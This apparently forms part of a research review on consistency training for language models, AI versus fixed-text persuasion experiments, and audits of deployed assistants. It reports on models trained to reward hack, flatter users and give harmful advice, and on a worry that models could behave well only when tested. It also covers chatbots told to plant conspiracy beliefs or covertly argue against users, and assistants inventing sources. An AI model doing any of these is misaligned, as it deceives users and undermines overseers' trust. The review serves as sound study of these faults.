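Training a model to answer consistently in two languages can make it less accurate in the stronger one. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to bring its English and Swahili answers together, adjusting both languages equally, Swahili accuracy rose by 2.3 points but English accuracy fell by 4.8. When they adjusted mainly the Swahili answers, Swahili gained 4.2 points and English held steady. With the opposite setting, English lost 11.7 points. Consistency rose by 7 to 10 points in all three runs, but it rose most in the run where English lost the most, so a developer who looked only at consistency would have picked the worst model.

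Most of these tests gave models a list of possible answers. In a small trial where models wrote out their own solutions to maths problems in English and Chinese, two models became slightly more accurate and more consistent.

Liu and colleagues also warn against making answers the same across languages when they should differ. A question about the legal age for buying alcohol may need different answers in Japanese and German, if the person asking means their own country.

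### Rewarding groups of equivalent questions

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each reply, whereas the methods so far need a target to copy, such as a saved answer or a majority vote. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) uses a method that samples several replies, compares each one's score with the group's average, and makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek developed the method for mathematics, where a group is normally several attempts at one problem. Prabhune and colleagues instead grouped equivalent questions, such as the same request from a boy and from a girl for advice on where to study for a master's degree in AI.

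Their reward has two parts. One is higher when a reply contains more information, and the other is higher when the replies to the boy and the girl contain similar amounts. They measure information by the entropy of the symbols in the text, which depends only on how often each symbol occurs. (This is not the entropy used to score consistency, which measures how replies divide among different answers.)

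Comparing entropy is a poor way to measure whether two people got the same advice. "Take two, not six" and "Take six, not two" contain the same words and letters, so their entropy is identical, but a reader following the second would take three times as many tablets. Two lists of completely different universities could also have equal entropy. And two replies with the same advice could have different entropy if one used a more varied vocabulary.

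The results are hard to interpret. Before training, the average entropy of job advice was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women, and afterwards it was 4.56 for both. For investment advice, the gap between men and women shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. But neither gap was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16), so there may have been little difference to remove. Prabhune and colleagues also describe the college recommendations becoming more alike after training, which is more relevant than the entropy figures, but it is only one example. Their model, Llama-3.2-1B, was also tiny by current standards. Grouping equivalent questions is still a good idea, and a reward that compared the advice itself would test it much better.

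### Training models that already have a fault

Most of these methods teach a model to imitate some of its own behaviour, so a lot depends on how good that behaviour is. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute by building 108 deliberately flawed models from seven open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

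- *Reward hacking*, which means exploiting loopholes in how somebody scores a task, for example by writing a program that works only on the test cases.
- *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here risky financial advice, leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- Sycophancy. These models learned from about 20 maths problems in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it. Many then also confirmed wrong answers, such as a user's belief that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).
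- Reliance on a *spurious correlation*, in this case treating any restaurant review that mentions "ambiance" as positive.

Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy | Spurious correlation |
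|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the reply the model finds likeliest, out of three | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| Generate three replies in different ways and let a ranking model choose | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Keep a reply only if it agrees with one in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 | +2.5 |
| Have the model improve its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 | +0.1 |
| Have the model grade its reply, and train on reply and grade | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 | −2.7 |
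| Match the answer to a neutral prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 | −13.2 |
| Match the activations from a neutral prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 | +9.5 |

Results varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani rely more on the share of runs in which each fault decreased. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. The spurious correlation weakened in half the runs, as would be expected by chance.

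They think the difference comes from how uniform each fault is. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, so comparing them revealed no disagreement. The reward-hacking replies varied widely, with some guessing at test cases and others repeating a question to push up a count. They also found that two models of different sizes differed about ten times as much in their reward-hacking replies as in their sycophantic ones. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's replies to different wordings.

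The sycophancy result seems to contradict the success of Chua, Irpan and Gautam with the same two matching methods. Africa and Mani explain that those researchers started with ordinary models, whose neutral answers are usually honest. Africa and Mani's own sycophantic models agreed with wrong answers about 78% of the time before consistency training, so their neutral answers were often sycophantic too. The result also depended on how the starting model had been trained. Across the first five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed (−0.2) in the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Commercial assistants go through similar training, so the danger is greatest for developers who apply consistency training early. Africa and Mani advise them to deal with sycophancy first.

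They also derive a rule for methods that generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. These methods make a fault more common if faulty replies tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. Suppose half of a model's replies flatter the user. If flattering replies always outscore honest ones, the best of three will be honest only when all three are, so 87.5% of the selected replies will flatter. If honest replies always outscore flattering ones, 12.5% will flatter. If the score is unrelated to flattery, the share stays at 50%. In a majority vote, by contrast, the outcome depends on how common the fault is, not on how the replies score.

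In most of Africa and Mani's tests, the score was only weakly related to the fault, so the rule predicted almost no change, but the faults changed a lot. In one experiment on reward hacking, training on a single reply worked about as well as training on the best of up to 16, or better. They conclude that the main cause is training on the model's own output, which shifts its behaviour whichever reply the method picks. In a control that supports this, they trained models on one plain reply to each prompt, and reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment fell in 80%.

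The results for sycophancy were different. The control barely changed it (−0.7 points), while four of the five methods that score, filter or revise replies raised it, so those steps may make sycophancy worse. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one of the methods was significantly worse than the control in a direct comparison, and most of them also sampled their replies more randomly, which could have contributed to the increase.

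The two matching methods produced impressive figures, but they may have greatly reduced the models' ability to answer questions. The resulting models scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. A model that can barely answer questions may also be too weak to find loopholes. The paper's breakdown of the same test by model gives lower scores for the other methods as well, so the size of the loss is unclear.

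The results also depended on model size. In all ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell. Ten runs are too few to be conclusive, but they are a good reason not to assume that a method that is safe on a small model is safe on a large one.

### Bland answers, rigid answers and frozen mistakes

The easiest way for an assistant to avoid contradicting itself is to say very little, for example by telling everyone to ask a pharmacist. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency training can lead to this. They say developers should combine it with training that rewards helpful, specific answers, or limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour. Liu's method includes such a limit. Prabhune's reward for information was also meant to prevent empty answers, although symbol entropy doesn't distinguish useful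 detail from padding.

Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore details that matter. If personal remarks are irrelevant in every training pair, the model may start to overlook "I'm on warfarin" as well as "I'm sure it's dangerous". Pres and colleagues answer that φ can be set to require a different answer as well as the same one, so a trainer could penalize the model for giving the same advice whether or not the user mentions warfarin. They admit that nobody yet knows when consistency training makes a model more robust and when it makes it harmfully rigid.

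Frozen mistakes, where the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording, are harder to deal with. φ detects no inconsistency in them, and training can leave the model more certain than before. Skipping questions without a majority answer, as Hejabi and colleagues do, helps only when the model is visibly unsure. It is better to train on correct answers wherever they exist, as they do for doses printed on a label. Liu and colleagues trained models on correct answers first and then for consistency. On four of the five models in their main comparison, this gave the highest consistency of any method, and accuracy stayed close to that of training on correct answers alone.

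Pres and colleagues also raise a more speculative worry. A model that has to behave consistently everywhere, and describe its own behaviour accurately, may develop a stable representation of itself. That could help it recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then. They reply that a model that describes itself accurately should be easier to audit, and might report an intention to deceive. Africa and Mani's results make this reply less reassuring. Their training strengthened sycophancy, which is a coherent fault, and they expect deception to be one too, though they did not test deceptive models.

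### Same facts, different tone

People who want consistent answers rarely want identical ones. Prabhune and colleagues propose that an assistant should give the same information in response to requests that are the same in every way that matters, and should personalize only for a legitimate reason that the user has made explicit. Every new employee should hear the same account of company policy, and every customer the same warranty terms. Medical advice can vary with age, pregnancy or other illnesses. A user can ask for meal plans that fit their religion, but the assistant shouldn't base meal plans on a guess about it. Prabhune and colleagues also suggest that a system might recommend different jobs in regions with different norms about men's and women's work, which many people would call discrimination.

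Pres and colleagues add that users should supply or agree to any profile that shapes their answers, and that the assistant shouldn't infer it from protected attributes. Even with that rule, developers have to decide question by question, or at least subject by subject, which attributes should affect an answer, because the same fact can be relevant to one question and not to another. For example, a person's sex may affect advice about a medicine but shouldn't affect which universities an assistant recommends.

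To train for this, a developer could have the judge compare only the claims that affect what the user should do, such as the dose, the interval, the warnings and when to get help. A separate reward could encourage the model to adapt length, vocabulary and warmth to the reader. Pres and colleagues describe a similar rule for groups of users with different preferences, in which answers within a group must agree on task-relevant content and respect the group's stated principles. The judge would need to check for omissions as well as contradictions, because a simplified answer for a teenager can leave out a warning without saying anything false.

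Copying a saved answer word for word is less suitable, since the model may learn the neutral answer's tone along with its facts. Matching activations could have the same drawback. Of the methods Africa and Mani tested, the one that compares formats comes closest to what is needed, because a judge model checked whether the replies had the same core meaning. But it compared formats of a single request, not requests from different people, and it made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

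Developers' published rules also distinguish facts from manner. OpenAI's Model Spec (February 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on the user's phrasing. The model may acknowledge why a user holds a view, but should not change its position just to agree. Anthropic's rule about looking up children's doses on the label is narrower. A specific rule like that is easier to train and test than a general request for consistency, because a judge can compare the number in each reply with the one on the label.

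## Experiments on people: conversation compared with fixed text

A developer can train an assistant to give everyone the same facts, but people may absorb them differently in conversation than in text. A fair test would give two groups the same information, one in conversation and the other as text, because people who receive more facts may change their minds for that reason alone. For example, researchers could give each reader a transcript of somebody else's conversation. None of the following experiments does this, so the difference in information between the groups matters as much as the result.

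### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI model that tried to persuade them. Some instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further than its message did (41% more), and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points further (52% more). That works out to a shift of about 7 points for the messages and about 10 for the conversations. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

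The two groups got different amounts of information. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one minute. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional checkable claim. If a chat contained ten more claims than the message, that relationship alone would predict a gap of 3 points, about as large as the one they measured. Giving the model details about the person added only 0.4 points, although a chatbot without those details can still adapt to what people type.

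A later experiment kept the conversation but made the AI's replies shorter and slower. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then made the AI write about 51 words per reply, down from nearly 300, and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. Its effect fell from about 14 points to 10, and it only tied with the debaters, who had been coached by then. The conversations had almost as many turns as before, so part of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote or how fast it replied. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

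*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The models and the advertisements also made different arguments, so this is weak evidence about format.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to a fair test, because the fixed text also addressed each reader's own reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In one experiment, each of 903 people then either discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, read a single message it had written for them, or chatted with it about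 an unrelated topic.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. After subtracting the fall in the unrelated-chat group, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. The plausible range is 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may have added a lot or nothing. People also got more information from the conversation, which could explain any advantage it had.

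The other experiment, with 1,290 people, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The ordinary version reduced belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction was only 3.8 points, even though the model was just as friendly and told more stories. When they told it to inform people without trying to persuade them, the reduction was 11.6 points. Facts and arguments therefore seem to account for most of the reduction.

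In the conspiracy experiment, halving the length of the replies did not measurably weaken the effect. This seems to conflict with the experiment on debaters, but that experiment cut the replies by more than 80%, while the shorter conspiracy conversations kept about two thirds of their factual claims. The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points or more, so it could easily have missed a loss of 4 points.

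Both experiments measured belief immediately afterwards. In an earlier study by the same three researchers, the effect of conversation lasted at least two months, but that doesn't show whether the effect of a single message would last as long. If it did, an assistant could write a tailored reply for the user to save, and someone else could check it before the next person with the same belief read it.

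### Health advice

Public health agencies' carefully written texts are a tougher comparison for a chatbot than a short message from a model. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to four groups. Their children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, or the parents were unsure whether they had. One group read their government's material, two talked to different versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, and one got no message. Readers and chatbot users had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

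The table shows how much each approach raised parents' intention to vaccinate, compared with no message. Effects are in standard deviations, and a dash means the researchers detected no effect.

| Approach | Typical length | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text | 589–680 words | 0.53 | Some effect | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 821 words | 0.48 | – | – |
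| Chatbot, short replies | 373 words | 0.33 | Some effect | – |

The government text did at least as well as the chatbots at first and was the only approach with a detectable effect after 45 days. The chatbots had the advantage of knowing each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, but more parents gave up on them partway through. None of the approaches led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated, an outcome that matters more than intentions. The text and the chatbots also differed in content, so the trial can't show whether reading or conversation works better in general.

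*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial from the same group, which compared a chatbot with a fixed message. The trial recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. GPT-4.1 wrote both the chatbot's replies and the fixed message, adapting them to details such as age and gender, and all participants had to spend at least three minutes on the material.

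Compared with no message, the chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the single AI message by 12.9 and a text written by experts by 7.5. Neither AI format was better than the expert text at encouraging people to have a colonoscopy, a more invasive test. The trial was too small to show that the chatbot and the AI message were equally effective, and chatbot users spent about three minutes longer on average. Still, for stool tests, the gap between the two fixed texts was far larger than the gap between the AI message and the chatbot, so the content seems to have mattered more than the chance to converse.

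### Planting false beliefs

Conversation with an AI can create false beliefs as well as correct them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that had been told to argue either for it or against it. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions.

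People also rated the model that misled them as more informative than the one that corrected them, and said its arguments were stronger. A user's satisfaction with a conversation is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

Simply telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief in the conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, while conversations against the theories remained about as effective. The model still raised belief somewhat with mostly accurate claims, perhaps because true facts can mislead when the speaker leaves others out. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to argue for the conspiracies.

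The false beliefs were also reversible. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second model rebutted the first model's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Like other corrections to conversations, a correction this specific requires a log of what was said.

Conversations that contain many claims are harder to check. In the political experiments of 2025, the prompts and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to make the conversations more persuasive, since telling another model to invent information made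 it no more convincing. A reader can hardly check 25 claims in nine minutes, whereas an expert can check a fixed text once for all its readers.

### Persuasion in private

All of those participants knew what the conversation was about. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

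Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In an imagined vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would shift the result by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, so it may have faded later. Both groups used a chatbot, so the experiment compares two kinds of conversation rather than conversation and fixed text.

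The hidden campaign was weak partly because 40% of its targets never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to steer people towards economics. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Even people who encountered them moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

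This is reassuring about hidden instructions on a single subject, but the design also shows that a chatbot can privately give different users opposite arguments. Supporters of a basic income heard arguments against it, and opponents heard arguments for it, from what looked like the same product. A newspaper that did this with its editorials would soon be caught, because neighbours could compare their copies. The chatbot's users had no common copy to compare, although they did become slightly more likely to rate it as biased.

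Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect such a campaign by looking for changes in a chatbot's replies to the same questions. The auditors might need several accounts with different political histories, since one account would receive arguments for only one side. Giving auditors access to complete logs, with privacy safeguards, would be better still.

### Learning and search

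In seven experiments with 10,462 people, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people who learned about a subject from an AI summary came away with shallower knowledge than people who used an ordinary web search, even when the core facts in the results were the same (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). In one experiment, described by the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators read advice that people had written after using one tool or the other. Without knowing which tool the writer had used, the evaluators rated the advice based on AI summaries as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

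This is good evidence about format because the researchers controlled the facts, but they compared a summary with a set of links. Melumad and Yun think people learn more from links because they have to find and combine the information themselves. If so, a fixed, citable summary would have the same weakness as one in a chat, because both save the reader that work. The news site PsyPost also notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might try harder with either tool.

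An AI reply may also follow the slant of the question. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) examines whether conversational search affects how widely people look for information and strengthens *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Even an accurate, non-sycophantic assistant could leave users with a one-sided picture if they only ask for evidence on their own side.

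Interaction can make people feel engaged without helping them learn. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than students who used traditional methods, but did worse on tests. In another, people who researched a topic with ChatGPT found the work less demanding than people who used a search engine, but seemed to explore the topic in less depth.

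AI tutors are a more promising use of conversation, since they can ask questions and respond to a student's mistakes. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review published in 2026, combined 12 randomized trials of personalized learning aids built on language models, with 955 students in total. Students who used the aids scored an average of 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of knowledge. But the results varied so much that the effect in a new trial could plausibly range from a large harm (−0.81) to a very large benefit (1.88), and the reviewers had very low certainty in the average. A tutor can also add practice, feedback and extra study time, so even a reliable benefit would not show that conversation had caused it.

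*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes an approach in which students use AI to clarify a problem and then a search engine to check the facts. This approach resembles Werder's advice to scholars, and it works only if students do the checking.

### Citations, trust and checking

Many assistants add links so that users can check an answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, which Ding, Facciani and colleagues presented at the 2025 AAAI conference on AI, reports an experiment on how these links affect trust. The researchers invited 303 people to ask ten questions each on any subject and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. People were randomly given answers with no citations, one or five. Some saw citations to web pages that a search had found for their answer, while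 others saw pages from previous participants' questions, which were usually unrelated to the answer.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Irrelevant citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did. The same model generated the text in the same way with or without citations, so the citations themselves probably raised trust. However, people asked their own questions, so the groups did not read the same answers.

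Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%, and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked one. Even these figures are generous, because they count moving the mouse over a citation number to see the page's address as checking, whether or not the participant opened the page.

When people had checked an answer's irrelevant citations, they gave it an average trust score of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. A quick look may have been enough to remove the extra trust that citations add, but people who were already suspicious were probably more likely to look. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it randomly assigned citations, not checking. The task was also low-stakes, and people might check more carefully before giving a child medicine.

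These results suggest a risk in making AI answers citable, because a permanent link and a date might also raise trust in a wrong answer. This is only a guess, since Ding and colleagues tested links from an answer to its sources, not links to the answer itself. An experiment could test it by showing people the same answers, some of them wrong, with and without a permanent link.

### Groups that share an answer

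None of these experiments tests the main benefit that Brown and Duguid claimed for documents, which is that a shared text gives a group something to argue about. The participants read or chatted alone, and the researchers measured what each one believed, intended or knew. The results therefore can't show whether Anna and Ben would settle their disagreement about painkillers faster, or more accurately, if they looked at the same saved reply.

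Researchers could compare fixed text with conversation directly by asking small groups to solve a problem with an assistant's help. In some groups, every member would see the same saved answer with numbered lines, and in others, each member would have a private conversation with the assistant. The researchers could put the same mistake in some of the answers and count how often each kind of group found it.

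It's unclear which groups would do better. Everyone might miss the mistake in a shared answer, while contradictions between private answers could alert a group if its members compare them. A third set of groups could have private conversations and then share the saved transcripts. They would have both varied answers and a text to argue over, but much more to read.

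## What audits and archives of deployed assistants show

In an experiment, researchers choose the model, write its instructions and keep every reply. But Anna and Ben use commercial products that a company can change at any time. To find out what people like them receive, outsiders have to question the product itself and save its answers, which researchers call an *audit*.

### How an outside audit works

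The auditor first settles on exact wording for the questions, since rewording alone can change an answer. For the painkiller question, an auditor might send Anna's exact words to ChatGPT fifty times in an hour, then another fifty times a month later. The first fifty replies show how much the answer varies by chance, which the auditor has to allow for when comparing them with the later fifty.

Auditors also have to choose what kind of account to use. A logged-out browser or a new account has no memories or saved preferences, so its replies are easy to compare, but they may differ from what a regular user sees. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) instead had ChatGPT and Gemini users put 13 set questions to their own assistants. The ChatGPT users also shared their assistant's stored memory and their custom instructions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot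 Interfaces* (2026) cites research showing that a model without memory can give different replies from those in real users' sessions, even when the prompts are identical.

Auditors may also ask their questions from several countries, because a search can return different pages in each. They save each reply with its links, the time and any model name displayed. Ideally they also save the linked pages, which can change.

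Even a careful auditor can't see what the assistant has stored about a user unless the user shares it, and usually can't see the operator's full instructions or which model replied. The company might also have been testing a new version on some users that day. If it updates the assistant without announcing it, the auditor may notice that the answers have changed but can only guess why.

### Differences between runs, assistants and countries

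In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, without logging in. They asked each service every question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 responses over four days in July 2026. All the questions called for a list, such as robot vacuum cleaners that suit a flat with pets.

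The table compares pairs of replies to the same question from the same assistant and country. Overlap is the percentage of distinct items across the two lists that appear on both, so two lists of eight with six items in common have a 60% overlap.

| Assistant | Both replies name the same item first | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% | 63% |
| Gemini | 66% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 66% | 57% |
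| All three | 68% | 60% |

Two people who ask for the same list within minutes of each other get a different first item about a third of the time. The lists don't necessarily contradict each other, because two different vacuum cleaners may be equally good. Lists were more stable for questions with objective answers than for subjective ones. Topic made little difference: lists about health varied roughly as much as lists about products.

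Answers also varied more between assistants than between repeated runs of the same assistant. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity never mentioned it and named the same three other sports all 100 times. Testing only one assistant would have made the answers look consistent. Changing the country had a much smaller effect on average, but for about one question in six it made a sizeable difference to at least one assistant's answers.

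These results suggest that small audits can be unreliable. Earlier research recommended seven or eight runs per question to check whether an assistant mentions a brand or a source. Eight runs were nearly always enough to identify the item an assistant most often put first if that item was well ahead of the next. When the top two were within ten percentage points of each other, eight runs identified the right one only 51% of the time, and 25 runs did so 60% of the time. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also found that questions written by researchers got more stable answers than questions from existing collections, many of which came from real chats. An audit that uses questions written by its own researchers may therefore make an assistant look more consistent than it is.

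Web search explains only part of the variation. ChatGPT's replies averaged 0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical lists and the top places count most. Pairs of replies that used the same search query and cited the same sites still averaged only 0.82. By contrast, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved quite different sources but produced similarly worded answers. Anna and Ben could then read much the same advice but get links to different pages.

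### Drift and proper updating

The best-known early study of change over time is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Those models are now out of date, but the study made many people aware that a product could change considerably while keeping its name.

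A change in an answer is only a fault if the facts have stayed the same, so an auditor has to track both.

| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The facts stay the same | Stability | Drift |
| The facts change | An out-of-date answer | A proper update, if the new answer is right |

An audit that only counted changes in answers would reward out-of-date ones. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. A better audit would test for drift with questions whose answers don't change, such as the dose on a label, and for failure to update with questions whose answers change on a known date.

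Detecting a change also takes many more runs than people might expect. Suppose the true share of replies that approve the painkiller combination falls from 70% in March to 50% in April. An auditor would need about 93 replies on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The time of day can matter too, because Tschisgale and Wulff found daily and weekly cycles in a frozen model.

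An audit that measures drift has to keep the wording of its prompts fixed throughout. In *Longitudinal Prompt Methods*, Omena describes questioning ChatGPT's search feature from December 2024 to June 2025 and adding new prompts along the way. One prompt, added in February, began by telling ChatGPT that it had been asked the same questions for a couple of months. That is a reasonable way to explore how an assistant describes its own changes, but it would be a poor way to measure drift because the prompt itself could change the later answers.

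Solid figures for drift in current products are harder to find than figures for run-to-run variation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected all their data within four days and make no claims about longer periods. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a benchmark for chatbots, and the title of its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that answers can change from one day to the next.

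### Whether the linked sources support the answer

Links should make this variation less worrying, since a reader can check an answer against its source however it is worded. One of the largest tests of whether readers can do this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 media organizations from 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 replies.

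Forty-five percent of the replies had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with problems in 72% of its replies, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18%. A sourcing problem could mean that the linked page didn't support the claim, that the reply had no sources, or that it made unverifiable claims about its sources. Missing links were mainly a problem with Gemini.

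Some of the faults would be hard for a reader to spot. Finland's Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that look thorough but don't support the text. ChatGPT answered the Swiss broadcaster SRF's question about China's exports with many figures that neither of its sources contained. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced plausible links to pages that had never existed, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on controversial subjects.

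The reviewers weren't neutral, because they worked for organizations that want AI companies to link to them more prominently and that lose visitors when people read an AI answer instead. One of those organizations, Canada's CBC, is suing OpenAI over copyright. The reviewers' questions also asked for a particular broadcaster's material, which is unusual and probably gave the assistants more chances to misrepresent it. Still, findings about whether a link works or a page contains a number don't depend much on the reviewer's opinions, because anyone can check them.

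Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a test in March 2025 that left less room for judgement. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The two studies' error rates aren't comparable, because identifying an article from an extract is a different task from answering a question and linking to a source.

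In the BBC's share of the tests, replies with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. This suggests improvement, but the second round switched to the free versions of the assistants, so the drop may not be due only to changes in the products. The assistants also refused less often, answering 99.5% of questions, up from 97%.

EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results, along with an international survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news. The October 2025 results are now more than a year old, and all four companies have since replaced or updated their models, so 31% is not a reliable estimate of the current error rate.

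Many chatbot answers come with no links to check. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can't Fact-Check AI* describes one person's informal test of six chatbots. When asked how the Enlightenment changed views of authorship, only Copilot and Perplexity cited anything. Gemini offered a button that searched afterwards for supporting and contradicting pages, which can help a reader but doesn't show where the answer came from. It makes sense that an assistant answering from its training, without a search, has no page to cite.

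Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through when an answer includes links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). The share of answers that people actually check may well be lower, since participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

### Why a source link doesn't make the answer citable

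Suppose Anna's assistant tells her to leave four hours between ibuprofen and paracetamol and links to the NHS page. Ben opens the link and reads that the two are safe to take together. The link shows him the NHS's advice but not the assistant's answer, so he has only Anna's word that it mentioned four hours.

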